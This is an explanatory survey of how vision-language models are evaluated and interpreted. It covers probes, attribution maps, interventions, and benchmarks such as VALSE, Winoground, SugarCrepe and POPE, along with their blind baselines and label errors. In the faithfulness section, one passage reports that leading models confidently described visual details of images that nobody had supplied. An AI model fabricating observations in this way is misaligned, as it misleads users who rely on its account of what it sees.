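# Evaluation suites and probing methods for interpreting vision-language models

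## How vision-language models work and what can be asked about them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both an image and text as input. Some VLMs output a number for how well the two match, while others output text, such as an answer to a question about the image. People use them to search photo collections, read documents and help interpret medical scans. Researchers test VLMs with evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They also study the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, which support different claims than a suite score does.

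### Paired encoders, and encoders joined to a language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. It has two encoders, one for images and one for captions. Each is a network that turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and both produce vectors with the same number of entries. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

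In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the model scored all N × N combinations of image and caption, and training raised the scores of the N real pairs and lowered those of the N² − N mismatched ones. N was 32,768, so each step scored more than a billion combinations. But a caption only had to score higher than the other captions in its batch, most of which described something else entirely. Training of this kind therefore does little to make the encoders distinguish "a red cup on a blue table" from "a blue cup on a red table".

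CLIP can rank captions that a user supplies, but it cannot write one. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, which can write captions because it joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. A projector, at first a single matrix W, connects the two. The encoder turns the image into feature vectors Z, and the projector computes H = WZ, a set of vectors with the same dimension as Vicuna's word vectors. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words.

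Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the projection matrix W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then adjusted W and the language model together, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning examples that a text-only GPT model had written from captions and object coordinates. They kept the CLIP image encoder frozen throughout, so the language model could not recover any information about an image that CLIP's vectors left out.

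Many later models keep this plan but change how the parts connect. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an open-weight family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. In these models, a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token. The models also take features from three levels of the vision encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model. Visual information therefore enters the language model at several depths, which makes it harder to say where in the network a fact about the image first appears.

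### From a photograph to the word "red"

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, processes an image and a text prompt. For example, the input might be a photograph of a red cup on a table and the question "What colour is the cup?" The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. CLIP's encoder computes one vector per patch. Every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of cup also carries some information about its surroundings. The projector maps the 576 vectors to 576 visual tokens. The question becomes a handful of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model receives the whole sequence with the image first.

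The language model is a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector that the layer updates by addition:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the output of the attention step, and f is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It does so through parallel units called heads, each of which takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens. The model forms its answer at the last position in the sequence, so attention has to carry the information that the cup is red from the cup's patches to that position.

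After the final layer the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for every entry in its vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A function called softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over all entries v

Suppose "red" has a logit of 12, "white" 10 and "blue" 9, and all other logits are far lower. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model prints "red". Many experiments record the gap between two logits (here 2 between "red" and "white") because it can shrink or grow while the printed word stays the same.

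Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, used questions close to the cup example, asking LLaVA for the colour of animals in photographs. In their account, the visual tokens already encode both the animal and its colour when they enter the language model. Attention heads in the deeper layers then match the animal in the question to the animal's patches and copy the colour across. When the researchers translated what those heads took from the 20 most important positions into vocabulary entries, the correct colour typically ranked first or second.

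In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between chosen positions and measured how far the answer's probability fell. In the LLaVA models they tested, information about the whole image passes to the question's words in the lower layers, information about the relevant object follows in the middle layers, and the combined information reaches the last position in the higher layers. Neo and colleagues found a more direct route, from the object's tokens to the last position, when they used object-identification questions, so the route may well depend on the task.

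The depth at which the transfer happens is more consistent. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured it in eleven open models and found that evidence about the object moves from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers.

### Four questions about one cup

| Question | Tool | Access the tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer "red"? | Evaluation suite | Outputs |
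| Do the hidden states hold the colour in readable form? | Probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states | Hidden states |
| Which patches and words did the answer depend on? | Attribution map, a score for each patch and word | Outputs, if the method hides parts of the input; internals, if it uses gradients or attention |
| Which internal parts did the answer need? | Intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state or component | Hidden states, with the power to overwrite them |

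A yes in one row doesn't determine the answer in any other. For example, a model that answers "white" for every cup will be right when the cup is white, without using the image. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, illustrate the same problem with a banana, whose colour a model can give from the question alone. The effect on scores can be large. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading closed models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing on multiple-choice items.

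A model can also answer wrongly because it relies on the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of everyday objects, for example making a strawberry blue. Three open models answered questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" correctly for 82–84% of the recoloured objects. Questions such as "What color are most strawberries?" don't require an image, but the models' accuracy on them fell from 84–87% with ordinary pictures to 38–47% with recoloured ones.

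Probes can also mislead, because they may infer a property from other information in the encoder's output. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to greyscale, evened out their brightness and trained probes to name each object's typical colour. On DINOv2-B, a widely used encoder, the probe was right for 43.8% of object classes not seen in training, compared with about 14% for always naming the most common of the ten colours. The pictures contained no colour, so the probe must have used what the encoder captures about shape, texture and kind of object. A probe that outputs "yellow" for a banana's vector may therefore be relying on the object's identity rather than its colour in the image. Cups are a better test object because they come in every colour.

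A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Most probes are linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. A model may store a colour in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses but the model's later layers can use.

Even when a probe reads the right information from the right source, the model may not use it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 test items on which altering the image barely changed Qwen3-VL's output. Linear probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished altered images from clean ones with an accuracy of 0.72–0.79, which was 0.66–0.71 higher than the rate at which the models' answers changed. This gap somewhat overstates the result, because guessing between two equally common classes already scores 0.5, whereas an answer that ignores the image has a change rate of zero. For Qwen3-VL, the way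 the items were selected also guaranteed a low change rate. The direction of the result is still hard to dispute, since the items were not selected based on the other five models.

The effect of changing a hidden state also depends on the layer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied ten open models. For each quarter of the picture, they averaged the hidden states at the names of objects in that quarter. They then added the difference between two of these averages to the hidden state, which should push the answer from "top-left" towards "bottom-right", for example. This had almost no effect on the answer in about the first eight layers, although earlier work had found position information there, and began to work only in the middle and deeper layers. In one model, Janus-Pro-7B, changes that strongly shifted the next-token probabilities of the answer options left the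 accuracy of full written answers unchanged.

Experiments by Vankadaru and DuTell show that a model's answer can depend on part of its input without needing a particular component. Their images contain an unexpected object, such as an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. Blurring that object reduced the logit gap in favour of the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed the gap by at most 0.13, so the answers depended on the object.

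The two researchers then disabled the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the image's answer. In Emu3-Chat, this reversed 25.2% of the answers that had followed the image, compared with at most 6.5% for random sets of heads. In Gemma-3-12B, it reversed only 1.8%. Gemma's answers still depended on the object, since blurring it or adding noise to it did more harm than doing the same to the rest of the picture, but very few of them needed those 20 heads. Other components may carry the same evidence all along or take over once the heads are disabled, and the removal test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Heads that are necessary are also not always sufficient. Amplifying them recovered the image's answer in only 12–33% of the cases in which a model had overridden the image.

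### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution maps and written chains of reasoning are both explanations of a model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging explanations: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

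A heat map that highlights the cup is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model answered "white" because cups are usually white and would have given the same answer with the photograph hidden. A faithful map would give the cup in the photograph a score near zero and the word "cup" in the question a high score. Many viewers would mistake this result for a fault in the explainer, the method that drew the map.

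Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation fits what they expect. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions even though every one would be false. Asadi and colleagues found something close to this in leading models, which confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average when asked about images that nobody had supplied. The descriptions read like ordinary visual reasoning, although no image could have influenced them.

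Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with the model's "true reasoning", so they use indirect tests. In one, they erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the computation it describes and will be wrong for some inputs.

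### Open weights and closed models

Probing a model requires reading its hidden states, and intervening on its internal parts requires overwriting them. Researchers need the model's weights to do either. The companies behind the strongest closed models sell access through an interface that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outside researchers can therefore run evaluation suites on these models and use attribution methods that hide parts of the input, but they can do little else.

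The study by Vankadaru and DuTell shows how the tests possible on open and closed models differed in late 2026. They disabled heads and replaced hidden states in open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, but could only vary the input to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When they cropped the picture to the unexpected object, these closed models kept the answer that matched the image on 83–91% of items, compared with 30–51% for a random crop of the same size. This is good evidence that the closed models' answers depend on the object, but it does not show which heads carry the visual evidence or whether a small set of heads does so.

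*CueClash* (2026) divides its methods in the same way. It evaluates frontier models on spatial relations by their outputs and probes the hidden states of only two models. In those two, information about depth reaches the language model, but much of it is missing from the maps that the models draw.

Claims about the internals of a closed model are extrapolations from open models unless its developer has studied them directly, and outsiders cannot repeat the developer's study. In the open models that Vankadaru and DuTell compared, most effects go in the same direction, and image evidence reaches the answer at roughly the same depth. However, the number of answers that the top 20 attention heads control differs more than tenfold between models. A general pattern may therefore carry over to a much larger closed model, but a list of heads or a percentage should not be expected to.

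The ten cases below start with VALSE and Winoground, which test whether models can tell a true caption from a similar but false one. POPE, MMStar and MMGist address how much of a score depends on the image. VLM-Lens, the pair MMVP and CV-Bench, and a study of diagrams compare the information in a model's internal vectors with its answers. Work on visual attention heads and sparse autoencoders examines the parts and features inside a model. The last three cases are about explanations. MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP divide credit between image and text, deletion and insertion tests score attribution maps, and GridVQA-X checks explainers on models whose reasoning is known.

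## VALSE and Winoground: telling a true caption from a near miss

A foil is a caption with one small change that makes it no longer fit its image. In a foil test, a VLM scores the true caption and the foil against the image and passes if the true caption scores higher. Researchers use foils to check whether a model's score reflects details such as how many objects there are, where they are and which of them is doing what, as well as which objects are present.

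### Six kinds of foil

For *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) assembled about 6,800 items covering six linguistic phenomena, using images and annotations from existing datasets. For each phenomenon, they wrote a separate rule for making a false caption, or foil. For existence, they turned the question "How many animals are shown?" and its answer "0" into the caption "There are no animals shown", then deleted "no" to make the foil. For plurality, they swapped "some flowers" and "exactly one flower". Counting foils change the number in the true caption. In one counting set, every true number is four or more and every false one is three or less, so a model that favours small numbers because they are common in captions will do badly. Coreference items add a question with a pronoun to a caption, as in "Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No", and the foil reverses the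 answer.

It is harder to change a spatial relation or an action so that the caption is false but still makes sense. For spatial relations, the researchers masked the preposition and used SpanBERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate replacements. For example, a cat playing with a pocket knife "on" a table became a cat playing "underneath" it. For actions, they either replaced the verb with one generated by a similar model or swapped the participants, so that "A man shouts at a woman" became "A woman shouts at a man".

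A foil can fail by sounding odd enough to spot without the picture or by still being true. To avoid odd foils, Parcalabescu and colleagues kept word frequencies similar in captions and foils. For plurals and spatial relations, they also discarded foils that an automatic grammar scorer rated below 0.8. To catch foils that were still true, they used a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If "A mother talks to her son" follows from the caption "A mother scolds her son", it can't serve as a foil. For plurals and spatial relations, they kept only foils that the model labelled as contradictions. They dropped this filter for actions because up to 97.1% of its "follows from" labels were wrong, so it would have thrown out many good foils.

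They then showed each remaining item to three crowdworkers, who did not know which text was the foil and could choose either text, both, neither or "I cannot tell". An item stayed in the benchmark if at least two workers chose only the true caption. Overall, 87.7% of items passed, with rates ranging from 94.6% for existence to 77.3% for the main coreference set. Even among the items kept, agreement was only moderate, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of them are probably debatable.

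One of the two main measures is pairwise accuracy. For an image I with caption C and foil F, it is the share of items on which

s(I, C) > s(I, F)

where s is the model's match score. Chance is 50%. The measure is lenient, because a model can rank a pair correctly while rating both texts as good matches. ViLBERT 12-in-1, a model trained on a dozen image-and-text datasets at once, ranked 75.7% of the main coreference pairs correctly. When it had to label each text separately as a match or a mismatch, it was right only 54.4% of the time.

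As a blind baseline, the researchers tested GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models that can't process images. They gave each model the two texts and counted the one it scored as more predictable as its answer. The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Phenomenon | Better of GPT-1 and GPT-2, no image | CLIP | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61.8 | 66.9 | 95.6 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
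| Counting, balanced set | 51.6 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| Counting, large true numbers | 69.5 | 57.5 | 77.3 |
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Actions, verb replaced | 66.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| Actions, participants swapped | 76.9 | 68.6 | 58.9 |
| Coreference, main set | 54.5 | 52.1 | 75.7 |

ViLBERT 12-in-1 nearly solved the existence test, which requires little more than detecting an object. But on spatial relations and swapped participants, a language model without the picture beat all five VLMs in the study. Some of the swapped captions are absurd ("A ball throws a tennis player"), and the filters evidently missed many less obvious oddities. A VLM could therefore score 75% on spatial relations without using the image. MM-SHAP, a method covered later, addresses this by estimating how much of the score on individual VALSE items comes from the image.

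A blind baseline also depends on which text-only model is used. On the counting set with large true numbers, GPT-1 scored 69.5% and GPT-2 scored 45.3%. A score near 50% from one text-only model therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut that another could exploit.

### Two images and one set of words

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, removed the text shortcut through the design of the test. Each of their 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs by hand. Caption C0 belongs to image I0 and caption C1 to image I1, and a model produces a match score for all four combinations. An item then receives three marks, each 1 or 0:

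- The text score is 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1), meaning that the model picks the right caption for each image.
- The image score is 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0), meaning that it picks the right image for each caption.
- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

Suppose a model assigns the four scores at random. The two comparisons in the text score involve different numbers, so they are independent, and both come out right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same holds for the image score. The group score requires all four comparisons to come out right, which happens exactly when the two true pairings have the two highest scores. Each of the six possible pairs of scores is equally likely to be the top two, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. It would be 1/16 if the four comparisons were independent, but they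 reuse the same four numbers. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, give the general formula for k images and k captions, (k−1)!/(2k−1)!, which is also 1/6 for k = 2.

Here are invented scores for an item about cups and tables.

| | I0: red cup, blue table | I1: blue cup, red table |
|---|---|---|
| C0: "a red cup on a blue table" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C1: "a blue cup on a red table" | 0.28 | 0.35 |

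The right caption scores higher for both the first image (0.30 against 0.28) and the second (0.35 against 0.33), so the text score is 1. But for C0, the wrong image scores higher (0.33 against 0.30), so the image score and the group score are both 0. This imaginary model gives I1 higher scores with either caption, perhaps because the photograph is sharper.

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this scoring penalises blind models heavily. A blind model that finds C0 more natural than C1 will choose C0 for both images and be wrong once, so its text score is 0. Its image score is also 0, because it gives each caption the same score with either image. It therefore does worse on Winoground than a model that guesses at random.

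That helps to explain the results. Crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and judged whether they matched. They scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on groups. The best text score of any model was 38.0%, from UNITER, and the best image score was 20.5%, from FLAVA. No model reached the 16.7% chance level on groups. VinVL came closest with 14.5%, and CLIP scored 8.0%. When the two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and similar lighting, most models scored zero on groups. Thrush and colleagues take this as a sign that the models always chose one image over the other, as in the invented example.

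### What the Winoground items demand

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked all 400 items by hand and found that 229 have some complication besides the caption's composition. In 38 items the decisive detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background. In 56 at least one image is very unusual, and in 50 a caption is awkward, ungrammatical or otherwise odd. Others require outside knowledge, such as what the French words "chaud" and "froid" mean on a sign. In some items a caption fits both images to some extent, so even a perfect judge could fail if shown one image-caption pair at a time. A few items are easier than intended because the shared words have unrelated meanings in the two captions, as in "banana split".

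CLIP's scores varied with these categories. Its image and group scores were zero on the 38 items with a hard-to-see detail, and it beat chance on all three scores only where the shared words had unrelated meanings. The models still did poorly on the 171 items in which Diwan and colleagues found no complications. The original conclusion therefore still holds, but a total over all 400 items mixes several abilities, so anyone measuring the effect of word order should report the 171 separately.

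The strict scoring also hid large differences between models. Diwan and colleagues had each model rank all 800 captions for every image. CLIP ranked the right caption in its top ten for 78.4% of the images, while LXMERT, an older model, did so for only 15.6%. On the original group score, CLIP got 8% and LXMERT got 4%.

### Shortcuts in the text

Hand-made items take a lot of work to make, and Winoground has only 400. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a test with more than 50,000 cases, called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Each case has a single image. In the attribution and relation parts, the model chooses between a true caption and one foil, for example "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the two order parts, it chooses between the true caption and four scrambled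 versions of it.

A test with only one image per case doesn't penalise a model that always prefers the more natural-sounding caption. Without using the image, such a model can reject a caption that says grass is eating a horse. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two text-only scorers on ARO and two similar suites. One was Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a grammar checker. On nine of the ten tasks, at least one of the two scorers beat all 17 versions of CLIP tested, even though CLIP had the images.

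Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the foils to make a test without this weakness. They first asked ChatGPT to rewrite captions by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation, and told it to keep the results sensible and grammatical. They then checked the foils against the images by hand and removed any that were still true.

In the last stage, they balanced the set. For each item, they subtracted the foil's plausibility score from the true caption's, did the same for grammar, and used the two differences as coordinates on a 100 × 100 grid centred on zero. They then compared each cell with the one diagonally opposite and discarded items at random from the fuller cell until both held the same number. As a result, for every item whose true caption sounds better by some margin, there is another whose foil sounds better by about the same margin. The finished set, SugarCrepe, has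 7,512 items, and humans score 97–100% on every type.

Lin and colleagues compared blind scores on both suites and added stronger blind models. These included OPT-2.7B, an ordinary language model, and BLIP, a VLM that can write captions, which they gave random noise instead of an image. All figures are percentages.

| Scorer | ARO relation | ARO attribution | ARO order (COCO) | ARO order (Flickr) | SugarCrepe replace | SugarCrepe swap | SugarCrepe add |
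|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Vera, blind | 61.7 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Grammar checker, blind | 59.6 | 58.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OPT-2.7B, blind | 84.7 | 79.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 58.5 | 66.6 | 45.8 |
| BLIP, noise image | 87.6 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| CLIP, real image | 59.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |

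Vera and the grammar checker fall to chance on SugarCrepe because Hsieh and colleagues used these two scorers to balance the set. The other blind scorers are therefore the real test of the balancing, and their results suggest it only partly worked. On swapped captions, BLIP with a noise image scores 77.1%, well above CLIP with the real image. A likely reason is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the foils, which may leave differences in style that plausibility and grammar scores don't capture.

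Several groups had tried to improve CLIP by adding foils to its training data, and the rebuilt foils showed that this had helped less than it seemed. Hsieh and colleagues trained one model on replacement foils made by the older rule-based method. On test foils of the same kind, it scored 94.5%, close to the human 95.3%, while a version of CLIP trained further on the same captions without foils scored 77.1%. On SugarCrepe's replacement foils, the two models scored 88.3% and 84.8%, so the advantage shrank from 17 points to less than four. Most of the apparent gain had come from learning to recognize artificial foils.

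Lin and colleagues also tried to remove the text's contribution from the score itself. A model that writes captions assigns a probability P(t | i) to a caption t given an image i. They estimated P(t), the caption's probability without any particular image, by running the model on noise, and then ranked captions by

P(t | i) / P(t)^α

where α sets how much of the text preference to remove. With invented numbers, suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen. The model gives "people are cooking in a kitchen" a probability of 0.005 and "people are posing in a kitchen" 0.004, so the foil wins. If the probabilities without the photograph are 0.004 and 0.001, the ratios at α = 1 are 1.25 and 4, and the true caption wins.

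On ARO's Flickr order task, this correction reduced BLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%. The full correction can overshoot because it inflates the scores of rare captions, but BLIP scored 99.1% even with a noise image, which shows that the task required almost no visual information. On Winoground, the correction raised LLaVA-1.5's text score from 36.3% to 44.3%. Its image score stayed at 37.0% because both comparisons in that score hold the caption fixed, so P(t) cancels out.

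### Scores in 2025

Newer models have surpassed the results for CLIP, ViLBERT and their contemporaries. Zhu and colleagues measured a Winoground group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The best earlier result they list is 58.75%, from GPT-4V with specially tuned prompts. On ColorSwap, a later test with the same two-by-two design, GPT-4.1 reached 91.1%. Closed models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are not their limit. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which were not available for GPT-5 when the tests were run in September 2025. Winoground has also been public since 2022, so later models may have been trained on some of its items.

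Paired encoders have hardly improved. SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, scored 10–13% on groups, still below chance. Attaching a language model does not solve the problem by itself. SmolVLM, a text-generating model with 256 million parameters, scored 7.25%, and LLaVA-1.5 reached only 27.5% in the tests by Lin and colleagues, even with the correction for text preference.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. They propose a looser criterion, under which an item counts as correct if the two true pairings together outscore the two false ones:

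s(C0, I0) + s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1) + s(C1, I0)

The cup example passes, since 0.30 + 0.35 is more than 0.33 + 0.28. Chance accuracy rises to 1/2, because two captions can be matched to two images in only two ways. Under this criterion, GPT-4.1 scores 91.4% and the base version of SigLIP rises from 10.25% to 67%. If each model matched some items reliably and guessed the rest, GPT-4.1 would be matching about 83% of items reliably and SigLIP about 34%.

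Zhu and colleagues present the 91.4% as the first result above the human level of 85.5%, but the human figure comes from the strict score and the 91.4% from a looser criterion. The looser criterion also relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image. The crowdworkers could not use this because they saw only one image and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues had suggested that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together. On the strict score, which was measured for both humans and GPT-4.1, the model was about 16 points behind.

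### From a score to a claim about internals

Passing a single-image test such as VALSE, ARO or SugarCrepe shows only that something in the model's computation distinguishes the caption from the foil. The score is evidence that the model used the image only if it exceeds the best known blind baseline, and the BLIP results show that this baseline can be far above chance. Question-answering suites have the same problem.

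Winoground supports the stronger claim that, in a model that scores well above chance, the arrangement of the words interacts somewhere with the content of the picture. If a model's score were just the sum of a number for the caption and a number for the image, with nothing relating the two, both sides of the looser criterion would be equal and the model would pass no items. The same would happen if the model ignored word order, because C0 and C1 would have the same score for any image. The test does not show where the interaction takes place or what it relies on. In a model such as GPT-4.1, it could take place in any layer of the language model, and it could use a general representation of who is doing what or a collection of narrower cues.

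For paired encoders the algebra goes further. Their score is the product t · v of a caption vector and an image vector, so the difference between the two sides of the looser criterion is

(t0 − t1) · (v0 − v1)

An item passes when the difference between the captions points in broadly the same direction as the difference between the images. SigLIP's 67% pass rate is modest evidence that its vectors hold some matching information about structure. The strict score obscures this information because it is also affected by bias toward particular images or captions.

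The formula also shows that a failure can have several causes. The two caption vectors may be almost identical, the two image vectors may be almost identical, or both pairs may differ in directions that do not correspond. To distinguish these causes, Diwan and colleagues generated paraphrases of both captions in each item and checked whether a linear probe could separate the two sets of hidden states. The probe succeeded 81.3% of the time for LXMERT and 84.7% for UNITER, compared with 10.9% and 19.0% in a control that divided the same paraphrases at random. CLIP's caption vectors were almost never linearly separable, but a nonlinear probe beat chance by about ten percentage points on items held out from training.

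The models therefore represented a difference between the captions, at least in part. Giving them the paraphrases as extra input barely helped. CLIP's group score rose from 9.5% to 9.75%, even though the researchers chose the settings that gave the best group score on the test itself. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is probably connecting the distinction in the text to the image. They did not run the equivalent experiment on the image side, so weak image vectors remain a possible cause.

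Probes trained to pick the correct match from the combined image-and-text states of LXMERT and UNITER were 48.5% to 59.5% accurate on new items, about the same as probes trained on partly flipped labels. The probes were trained on only 300 Winoground items, so their low accuracy is weak evidence that the combined states lack the information.

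## POPE, MMStar and MMGist: how much of a score depends on the image

Most of the scores that developers publish for VLMs come from question-answering suites. These suites cover many more skills than a set of caption foils, from counting objects to reading charts. As with caption foils, though, a model can often answer without the image. Researchers have tried to fix this by filtering the questions, and they have damaged the images to test how large the problem is.

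### How a general suite is built

The questions in a suite may be new or come from existing labels or older suites. AI2D covers science diagrams, and MMMU covers 30 college-level subjects. POPE's questions come from the labels of a photo collection and test whether models report objects that are not in the image. MMStar and MMGist consist of questions selected from older suites.

Most suites ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions because a program can mark the answers more easily than free text. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) first scored captions by the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the photograph. LLaVA's share rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the prompt asked for a brief description instead of a short caption.

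*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the open model Qwen3.5-27B once on 18 widely used suites takes 775 GPU hours. A smaller suite takes less compute but measures each skill less precisely. MMStar has 1,500 questions, 250 for each of six skills, and divides these skills into 18 sub-skills. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points for the whole suite, 6 points for a skill and 11 points for a typical sub-skill. A five-point lead on one skill may therefore be due to chance.

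The table compares five suites. The blind scores for AI2D and MMMU are averages over five small models tested by Yuan and colleagues. The MMStar figure is the best score among 22 language models in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the suite. The POPE range comes from *Seeing without Looking*, in which Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven VLMs a black picture.

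| Suite | Size or scope | Format | Chance | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 9,000 questions in its most common version | Yes or no | 50% | 50–57% |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | Multiple choice | 24% | 66.7% |
| MMMU | 30 college-level subjects | Mostly multiple choice | 22% | 51.2% |
| MMStar | 1,500 questions, six skills | Multiple choice | 25% | 26.4% |
| MMGist | 7,262 questions, seven skills | Multiple choice, yes or no, short answers | Varies | Not reported |

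### POPE and its labels

For POPE, Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. For each photograph, they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

The test's difficulty depends on which absent objects it asks about. The random split chooses them at random, the popular split uses the objects that are most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial split uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, as a keyboard does with a mouse. Each split has 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 whose answer is "yes". With two more image collections, the full benchmark has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

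Some early models answered "yes" to almost every question. LLaVA did so 95–99% of the time, so its accuracy was only 51–54%. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, scored 88.7% on the random split, 81.4% on the popular split and 74.4% on the adversarial split. It was evidently more likely to report an absent object if the object was common or suited the scene.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of present objects to which the model says "yes"):

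F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%. A model that flips a coin gets 50%. F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of "yes" answers.

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 photographs and agreed on each answer. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the COCO annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background, and 4.3% were ambiguous. A model that answered every clear question correctly would therefore lose marks on about 5.5% of POPE's questions.

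Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%. Most of the wrong labels were "yes", so the original scoring favoured the model that answered "yes" more often.

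Label errors now account for most of the wrong answers that POPE records for good systems. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for choosing where a VLM should look in an image. Of the 234 POPE answers that its system got wrong after a single look, 137 were right under the corrected labels, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and only 56 were clear mistakes.

### Filtering questions with text-only models

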